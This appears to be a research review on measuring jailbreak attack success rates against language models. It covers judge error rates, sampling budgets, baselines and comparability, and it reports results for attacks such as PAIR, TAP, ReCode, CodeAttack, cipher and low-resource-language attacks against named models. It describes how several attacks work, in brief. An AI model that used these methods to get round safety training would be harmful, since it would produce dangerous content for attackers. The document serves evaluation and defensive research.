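In September 2026, Mu compared HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter, a judge that extracts the relevant parts of a response before assessing them. The comparison used two existing collections of responses labeled by humans. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and excludes refusals, so nearly all of its responses are harder cases.

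JADES came first on both JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. On JailbreakQR, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT came second at 89.5% and HarmBench third at 88.3%. On JailMeter-Eva, people labelled 73 responses as successes and 257 as failures. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages that Mu reports.

| Judge | Agreement on JailMeter-Eva | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes missed |
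|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 30 | 18 |

The JailbreakBench judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but a judge that rejected every response would have agreed with them 78% of the time. More than a third of the 85 responses that the JailbreakBench judge accepted as successful attacks were failures.

JADES beat StrongREJECT by only 11 responses in one collection and seven in the other. Mu ran the five judges that need a general-purpose model on the same uncensored version of Qwen, at temperature 1. At that setting, a judge may give the same response different verdicts on different runs, so a lead of seven responses might disappear if the test were repeated.

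The shared model makes comparing methods fairer, but the results do not describe the judges as other papers have used them. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for instance, ran JailbreakBench's judge on Llama-3-70B. Mu also used the written version of StrongREJECT rather than the fine-tuned one.

Mu acknowledges that each collection came from researchers who had also designed one of the judges. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same creators, who may have used the same idea of success for both, so JADES's first place on JailMeter-Eva is stronger evidence than its result on JailbreakQR. Both collections are in English. The binary comparison also counts partial successes in JailbreakQR as successes, which favors lenient judges over strict ones.

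### How judge errors change the success rate

Even a judge that agrees with people more than 90% of the time can produce a badly wrong success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, derive the size of the error for the simplest case, with one response per request. Let a be the true success rate. The judge accepts a share TPR of the real successes, which make up a of all responses, and a share FPR of the failures, which make up 1 − a. Adding the two gives

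expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and an attack works on 2% of requests, the expected measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%. This is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the measured successes are false positives.

The same judge understates the success rate of a strong attack. If the true rate is 80%, the formula gives 73%. The errors cancel when the true rate is exactly one-third, and the judge overstates any rate below that.

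A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the true 2% in the first example, but when success is rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the FPR. Using an FPR of 6% instead of 5% would give 0.8%. Estimates of the FPR are seldom that precise. JADES made ten mistakes on 257 failures, a rate of 3.9%, but with so few mistakes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

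Using the same judge for every target does not solve the problem, because its error rates can differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second model appears less safe only because the judge labels more of its responses as successful attacks.

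A judge's error rate can differ between target models. In experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the judges often mistook a characteristic safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that meaningless suffixes may confuse the target into producing the kind of fabricated text that judges tend to accept. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

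The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of attempts, as does the chance of a real success. If a judge has an FPR of 3% and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of 50 failed attempts on a request as a success 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Keeping that figure below 5% would require an FPR of about 0.1%, far lower than that of any judge in these comparisons.

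The worst case is that the judge's errors are independent across attempts. But errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of response, and a model may give the same kind every time it receives a particular request. At the other extreme, the judge might wrongly accept every response to 3% of requests and none to the rest, so the false success rate would stay at 3% however many attempts the attack made. Real attacks fall between these extremes, and validating the judge on single responses does not show where. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this in their Best-of-N experiments by reading every response the judge had accepted.

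### Eight attacks and three judges: the October 2026 experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were among the eight. The other five work as follows:

- The low-resource language attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translates the responses back into English.
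- DeepInception puts the request inside a science-fiction story with several layers.
- The in-context attack places 20 examples of answered harmful requests before the real one.
- PAP has a model rephrase the request using five persuasion techniques.
- Rewriting has the target model rephrase the request itself.

The three judges were refusal matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and a rubric judge (Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions). Researchers on an earlier project had trained the classifier on people's preferences between pairs of responses. A score above 0.5 from the rubric judge counted as a success.

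The table combines the three target models, so each percentage is a share of 150 cases. When an attack produced several candidate responses, it counted as a success under refusal matching and the rubric judge if any response passed. The classifier judged only one response, which a separate scoring model picked.

| Attack | Candidate responses | Refusal matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
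| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight under refusal matching but last under the rubric judge, below even sending the request unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that the scoring model had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had apparently treated translation as the task. Translation may also change the wording of a real refusal so that it no longer matches any phrase on the list.

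The classifier made the same mistake. It accepted 40 of those 50 Vicuna responses, but 31 of the 50 only translated the request, so at least 21 of the responses it counted as successes contained no answer.

PAP moved in the opposite direction, from seventh place under refusal matching to first under the rubric judge. On Vicuna, the rubric judge accepted at least one response to each of the 50 requests, while refusal matching did so for only 46. For the other four, every candidate response contained a refusal phrase, but the rubric judge found at least one of them harmful. These look like cases of refusal matching's second error, rejecting harmful answers that contain disclaimers.

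No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier counted none of the DeepInception responses as successful attacks, while the rubric judge counted 37.3%. For the low-resource language attack, the classifier counted far more successes than the rubric judge. Without human labels for each response, the experiment can't show which judge was right in most of these disagreements.

The rubric judge also seems to have made little use of its graded scale. PAP's average score on Vicuna was a perfect 1, so the judge gave full marks to a response to every request. Most of the other averages were close to the success rates. For example, DeepInception averaged 0.4975 on Qwen3-8B, where its success rate was 50%. The judge may have given most accepted responses full marks and most others zero, which would produce this pattern, although averages alone can't prove it. If so, the ratings are of little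 use for comparing the quality of successful answers.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on Vicuna that changed the attacks' budgets but kept the same judge. In the main test, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded 32% of the time under the rubric judge, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded 64% of the time. In the follow-up, DeepInception had five responses per request and rewriting had one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%, reversing their ranking.

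The equal limit of five responses did not make the comparison fully fair, because rewriting also uses calls to rephrase and check its prompts. Cutting rewriting to one search also removed four of its five starting points, which may have hurt it more than the smaller number of responses did.

When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request 100 times, the success rate was 100% under refusal matching, 50% under the rubric judge and about 42% in an informal manual check. By the formula for repeated attempts, if refusal matching wrongly counted just 5% of failed responses as successes, independently each time, it would report a success rate of over 99% after 100 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The 100% is therefore almost no evidence of harmful behaviour.

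By the same calculation, the rubric judge could reach 50% through mistakes alone if it wrongly accepted 0.7% of responses. The manual check makes this unlikely, because it confirmed most of the cases the judge had accepted. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the check relied on one author's subjective view of success.

They list several other limits. The experiment covers three small open models and 50 requests, and they did not repeat the full set of attacks to see how much the results vary, so they do not claim statistical significance. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a StrongREJECT judge, and the accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured for other models does not apply to it. Qwen3-30B also wrote PAP's prompts and guided PAIR's search, so the final judge was not independent of those two attacks. PAIR still scored only 20.7%, but PAP ranked first, so its result deserves more caution.

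### Whether the answers are correct

A rubric that scores how specific and convincing an answer is does not measure whether the answer is correct. A model judge may also be poor at noticing errors. In a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, three models rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, before and after faulty reasoning was added. Qwen3-8B's average rating fell by 4.5 points, but Llama 2-7B's fell by only 1.1. These models were smaller than the rubric judge and had a different task, so the result is a reason for caution about model judges in general but does not measure the rubric judge's accuracy.

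Souly and colleagues had already found signs that jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied their 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered them anyway, and to ordinary multiple-choice questions sent to GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers in both tests.

The link between fewer refusals and worse answers is partly a result of the method, because Souly and colleagues measured refusals by refusal matching. A jailbreak that makes a model produce nonsense gets few refusals by that measure and also gets bad answers. The drop in GPT-4o's score on the multiple-choice questions is better evidence, since those questions have known answers and can be scored without a judge.

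Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, extended this idea to questions that models refuse. They made models treat harmless questions as forbidden, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers against the known solutions. They used one set of biology questions related to biosecurity and two sets of maths problems. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse either with an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning.

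For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's own safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite school maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking without changing the calculation, and Claude refused 93% of them. To check that the strange wording had not made the problems harder, they also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version Claude could solve.

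They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A) / A₀

Here A₀ is the original model's accuracy, and A is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from the attack's success rate.

Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained were correct, a tax (the share of the original accuracy lost) of 91%. A judge that counted any non-refusal as a success would have accepted all of these answers. The highest tax in any experiment was 92%.

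Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban made the model answer again with no loss of accuracy, so it had not lost its ability to do maths. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example answers, also preserved most of the model's accuracy, although it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. The jailbreak tax therefore depends on the attack. It was not clearly related to the success rate, and it did not change consistently with larger models or harder problems.

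On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The loss was much smaller than on Llama and is probably more relevant to real attacks, because the refusals came from the developer's own safety training.

PAIR was among the best attacks according to StrongREJECT, yet it caused the largest drop in maths accuracy (the "jailbreak tax"). One possible explanation is that PAIR rewrites the whole prompt. If a rewrite changes a number in a maths problem, the answer will be wrong, whereas a request for general advice can be heavily reworded and keep its meaning. Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR instructed to leave the question unchanged. Another possible explanation is that StrongREJECT gives credit to answers that sound right but are wrong. Because the two studies used different questions, their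 results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Maths is also an imperfect stand-in for harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instructions for a dangerous activity may need to be correct to cause harm, while a harassing message can cause harm even if nothing in it is accurate. There is less evidence of a jailbreak tax on open-ended tasks. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, found little loss of ability, but it tested only one jailbreak.

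Later researchers have begun to use the same approach. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) tests a new attack on a Llama model fine-tuned to refuse maths, with 300 problems in each setting. It separately measures how often the model answers and how often it is right.

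## When two attack success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, but the first figure is for survival after two years and the second after three. Testing more patients would not make the comparison fair, because the two figures measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak papers often make the same mistake when they compare success rates.

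### What a success rate estimates

Researchers measure an ASR on a small set of requests, but they usually want to draw a wider conclusion about a model or an attack. The measured rate is then an estimate of an unknown quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Four choices determine what that quantity is:

- the population of requests that the test set is supposed to represent
- the criterion for success, which the judge can only approximate
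- the conditions, such as the target model, its settings and the attacker's access
- the way the researchers combine several attempts into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The quantities that the two rates are meant to estimate must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A confidence interval addresses neither condition, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

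The way of combining attempts causes much of the trouble, partly because many papers and their published code leave it unclear. Let p(x) be the chance that a single response to request x succeeds, and assume that responses are independent. Then the estimands for one response and for the best of K responses are

one response: average of p(x) over all requests
best of K: average of 1 − (1 − p(x))ᴷ over all requests

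Both appear in papers as "attack success rate", and so do several other quantities.

| What the rate measures | Example |
|---|---|
| One response per request succeeds | GCG with one final suffix per request |
| At least one of K responses succeeds | Best-of-N |
| At least one of several templates works on a new request | GPTFuzzer's five best templates in its transfer test |
| The best single template works on new requests | GPTFuzzer's best template in its transfer test |
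| The best single template works on the requests used to choose it | GPTFuzzer's top-1 ASR |

Success rates with the same name can measure different things. "Top-1" in the GPTFuzzer paper refers to the best single template, while other papers use it for a request on which any attempt succeeded.

### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' first case is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared GCG with a new attack called Generation Exploitation. The new attack keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its tokens, such as the temperature. On Llama-2-13B, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

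Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps, but the target model then generated only one response to the final prompt. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. A 0.6% chance per response, the same for every request, would be enough to produce Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate.

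With its standard settings, GCG evaluates about 256,000 candidates in 500 steps, so generating 392 responses may well take less computing. That could justify the comparison, but only as a claim about success for a given amount of computing. GCG could also have sampled more than one response with little extra computation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging responses to 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

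They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 responses from Llama 2 models with each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature, even where the single-response rate did not.

This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the same average success over more requests. Suppose a model always answers two of ten requests and never answers the other eight. Its success rate is 20% for both a single response and the best of 49. If it instead answers each of the ten requests 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. The real changes were similar but less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try,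 while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

With a single response per request, the unchanged request succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a fairer comparison could have favoured GCG.

### Resampling against the best of 17 attacks

In the second case, Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but tried the unchanged request only once. On Llama-2-7B, the best method was the template-based random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, with an attack success rate of 88%, compared with 31% for the unchanged request.

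Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama-2-7B to each of the same 160 requests, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model.

The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which makes the output much more varied than usual. Huang and colleagues went no higher than 1.0, and higher temperatures helped repeated sampling in the experiment with 49 settings. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses per request from the same model at temperature 0.8 and measured a 50% success rate with a rubric judge, though they used different requests. The 83% therefore applies to an attacker who can choose the temperature.

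Resampling is also a much weaker attack on some other models. In the control experiment for Best-of-N, 500 copies of the unchanged request succeeded only about 3% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result on Llama 2 shows that a single plain query is the wrong baseline for an attack with 50 attempts, but it doesn't prove that elaborate attacks are useless.

### Requests that break no policy

A 31% success rate for plain requests is suspiciously high for a cautious model like Llama 2. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. In some categories, such as adult content, plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time on some models.

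Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one on adult content about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They also compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

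Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Those rates mostly count answers that OpenAI may have been willing to allow. Many of the borderline requests begin with "Can you", so a model can answer that it is able to help without doing anything forbidden. In the sample responses they published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

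Harmless requests also distort comparisons between attacks, even if every attack uses the same test set. Suppose 30% of the requests in a test set are harmless and the model always answers them. Two attacks that succeed on 20% and 40% of the harmful requests will then score 44% and 58%. The second attack succeeds on twice as many harmful requests, but its measured rate is only about a third higher.

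The 83% from resampling has the same problem, since it comes from the same 160 requests. It can still serve as a baseline for attacks tested on those requests, but it overstates how often Llama 2 gives harmful answers.

Comparing success rates between categories needs even more care. A model may appear more vulnerable on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would be meaningful if each set of requests represented what real users ask in that category, because the rates would then describe how the model behaves in actual use.

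### Why the same procedure is not enough

The usual way to make attack success rates comparable is to standardise the requests, the judge and the settings. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is insufficient because the same judge can make different mistakes on different models. In their example, such mistakes gave two equally vulnerable models measured success rates of 46% and 60%.

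In the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, two judges rank the same two models' safety in opposite orders. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model-based judge put it at 64% and 36%. At least one of the judges must err differently on the two models' responses, and using that judge for both models would repeat the error.

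Contaminated test data can also make two success rates incomparable, even when the procedure is fixed. If a developer trains a new model on a public set of test requests, the same test no longer measures the same thing in the old and new versions.

Attack success rates don't have to come from the same procedure to be comparable, because different procedures can measure the same concept. For example, researchers comparing toxic speech in English and French need one definition of toxic speech, but they may need a different test for each language.

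This argument applies to comparisons, but much safety testing is meant to find out whether a model can produce a harmful answer at all. One such answer proves that it can, however many attempts it took.

### One attack, many settings

Most attacks have settings that the attacker must choose, and a paper's headline result usually comes from one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to report alongside it. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average:

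VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is zero if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

Suppose an attack has three settings and the test set has ten requests. Setting A succeeds on requests 1 to 6, B on requests 5 to 8, and C on requests 1 and 9. The success rates are 60%, 40% and 20%, with a mean of 40%, so the VSM is 0.33. Together the settings succeed on nine requests, so the union coverage is 90%. The best rate of 60% is higher than an attacker would get from a typical setting, but lower than the 90% they would get by trying all three.

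Maple and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests. They ran each of its three sets of instructions for the attacker model, which they call templates, with a limit of one, two or three rounds, making nine combinations. They also tested 36 combinations of two settings for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. The HarmBench classifier judged all the responses.

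| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

The gaps are large, but much of PAIR's comes from differences in the number of rounds. Its mean of 39.7% includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds, which succeed less often. With three rounds, the three templates succeeded 53%, 55% and 69% of the time on Mistral-7B, a mean of 59%, so the VSM for the choice of template alone is only about 0.14.

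The union also allows more attempts: three templates with three rounds each can use nine per request, while the best template alone had three. The results give no clear sign that the templates specialise, although Maple and colleagues interpret the higher coverage as a sign that different templates work on different requests. If each template's successes had fallen on requests at random, the three together would have covered about 93% of requests with three rounds and 49% with one. The actual figures were 88% and 48%. Running the best template three times, with three rounds each time, would show how much of the extra coverage comes from repetition.

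One of the cipher's two settings is the number of letters it leaves unchanged, and on all three models the best result came with this number at 26. By that definition, the cipher changed no letters, so the model received the request in ordinary text after the teaching examples. The 81% on Mistral-7B may therefore reflect how often the model answers plain requests more than the strength of the attack. Testing the plain request on its own would have settled the question, but the experiment did not include that test.

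Both measures also depend on which settings researchers test. Adding nine useless settings to the PAIR experiment on Mistral-7B would halve the mean and raise the VSM from 0.43 to 0.71 without changing the threat. Union coverage cannot fall as researchers add settings. Maple and colleagues accept that nobody can test every setting, and ask authors to list those they tried and report the result for each. This is the most useful part of their proposal, since readers could then calculate whichever summary suits their question.

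They also argue that the best setting isn't the only one that matters, even if a real attacker would use it. They agree that the best rate is worth reporting, but a defender also needs to know which other requests are exposed. An attacker also may not know in advance which setting is best for a given model.

The choice of attacker model can matter as much as the template. *Diagnose Before You Refine* reports results for TAP and PAIR against Qwen2.5-7B, with two attacker models and ten target queries per request. With Mixtral as the attacker, TAP succeeded on 76% of requests and PAIR on 57%. With Vicuna-13B, TAP fell to 32% and PAIR to 37%. The ranking reversed, so a paper that used only one of these attacker models could have put either attack first.

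### The baselines a new attack needs

These cases point to three baselines for any paper that introduces an attack:

1. The unchanged request, with the same number of responses, the same model settings and the same judge as the attack.
2. Best-of-N with the same budget. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a stronger baseline than resampling, and it also costs little to run because it needs no attacker model.
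3. Earlier attacks, rerun on the same target models with the same requests, budget and judge.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unchanged request with both a single attempt and the full budget, and reporting success at several budgets. The ranking of attacks can change when their budgets change. In the researchers' follow-up experiment, two attacks switched ranks when one got more responses per request and the other got fewer.

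The broadest evidence on this point comes from He and colleagues, who reran 11 attacks with equal limits on queries to the target model. The table shows average success rates across five models on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 4. ReNeLLM has an attacker model reword the request, then places it inside another task, such as completing code.

| Attack | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
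|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP beat Best-of-N when each had ten queries but lost to it when each had 100. PAIR ranked last of these five attacks with one query, third with five, and last again with 30. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed, hand-written templates that present the request as a programming task, averaged a 91.2% success rate with at most eight queries.

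Attacks that use the same number of target queries can require different amounts of effort. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target query but an average of 17 calls to its attacker model, while PAIR needed up to 13 target queries but only about seven attacker calls. The budget used by He and colleagues also excludes the work of writing templates, which favours CodeAttack. It may disadvantage methods that build up reusable material, such as AutoDAN-Turbo, whose warm-up counts against the query limit.

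The judge is another possible source of error, since each of the 100 attempts is another chance for a false positive. For CodeAttack, the choice of judge made little difference. Its success rates on two open OpenAI models were 89% and 82% with Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and 86% and 76% with GPT-4o. That check doesn't cover Best-of-N, whose garbled prompts may draw responses that are harder to judge.

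### How far the 2026 papers comply

He et al. include Best-of-N and rerun the earlier attacks, but they don't report results for the unchanged requests, so a reader can't tell how many the models would have answered without an attack. Because the target models ran at temperature 0, sending each unchanged request once would have been nearly enough to provide this baseline.

*Diagnose Before You Refine*, which introduces an attack called JSB, meets only the third requirement. It reran PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo with ten target queries and the same attacker model, and used two judges that had not guided any of the searches. This is a sound comparison of four attacks of the same general kind, but it doesn't show whether any of them would beat Best-of-N, which came close to TAP with ten queries in He and colleagues' tests.

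Nguyen and colleagues reran eight attacks, but with unequal budgets. In their main experiment, they tried the unchanged request once, while some attacks got several attempts. They tried the unchanged request 100 times only on Llama 2, and they did not test Best-of-N. They also ran the target models at different temperatures (0.8 for Llama 2 and Vicuna, 0.6 for Qwen3), which complicates comparisons between models.

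In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report a 100% success rate on all 36 target models for a system that combines a genetic algorithm with an attacker model and a library of strategies. They did not rerun any earlier attacks for comparison, but copied the figures from the original papers, which used different judges, budgets and model versions. The main comparison in RAILS also relied on copied figures.

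Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the judge guiding their search also produces the reported success rate, and that the search stops as soon as this judge accepts a response. They therefore describe the 100% rate as a sign that the search succeeded within its iteration limit, and call the results a catalogue of models rather than a ranking of attacks.

A success rate of 100% on every model can't be used to rank the models either. The number of queries to the target model might be, and its median was 24 per request across 211 requests on five of the models. But the strategy library carries over from one run to the next, so a model tested later faces a better-equipped attacker. To compare the models fairly, each search would have to start from the same copy of the library.

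None of these papers provides all three baselines.

### What the evidence covers, and current models

Most of the measurement experiments used small open models. Chouldechova and colleagues resampled Llama 2, a 2023 model. Maple and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and say that testing every setting on closed models would cost too much. The argument about comparable quantities doesn't depend on the model, but the size of each effect does. An 83% success rate from resampling on Llama 2 can't be used to predict the rate on a 2026 model.

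He and colleagues also tested three newer closed models, with a limit of 20 queries to the target. They used JailbreakBench's 100 requests and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest score on a five-point scale. Their own attack, ReCode, softens the wording of the request, garbles some characters and embeds the result in code.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
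|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack, eight templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| ReCode without the code | 49% | 70% | 57% |

Automated attacks with text-only access could therefore still jailbreak these models on about half the requests or more. Best-of-N did poorly, but it had only 20 attempts, while its original tests used up to 10,000.

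The ranking of the models in the table depends on the attack. Gemini looks by far the safest under TAP but the most vulnerable under ReNeLLM. An attacker can choose the method, so the highest rate in each column is more relevant to a defender than the average. Even that rate is only a lower bound on union coverage (the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded), because different attacks may have succeeded on different requests.

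The ranking of attacks can depend on the scoring instructions too. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode succeeded more often than TAP (46% vs. 43%). When GPT-4o scored the responses with StrongREJECT's instructions instead, TAP had the higher average score (0.58 vs. 0.46).

The Claude results also reflect both the model and the interface's content filter. The interface marked 40% of ReCode's queries to Claude as blocked by the filter, but only 15% when the attack left out the code. The same model might give different results through an interface with different filters.

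*Diagnose Before You Refine* covers three smaller closed models, with ten target queries, 100 AdvBench requests and the HarmBench classifier as judge.

| Attack | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 22% | 2% | 39% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 22% | 4% | 44% |
| TAP | 62% | 15% | 67% |
| JSB | 66% | 19% | 78% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 was the hardest target for all four attacks. This comparison between models is more reliable than most because the requests, budget, attacker model and judge were the same for each target. It still assumes that the judge is equally accurate for all three targets.

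TAP succeeded on 43% of requests against Sonnet 4.6 and 15% against Haiku 5.5, but the two tables don't establish that Claude became safer. The first test allowed 20 queries and the second ten, and the requests, attacker model and judge were also different. The attempts may also have counted differently, since He and colleagues recorded a success if the judge accepted any response, while JSB submits one selected prompt for the final judgment. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and only a test of both models under the same conditions could show whether Haiku 5.5 is harder to jailbreak.
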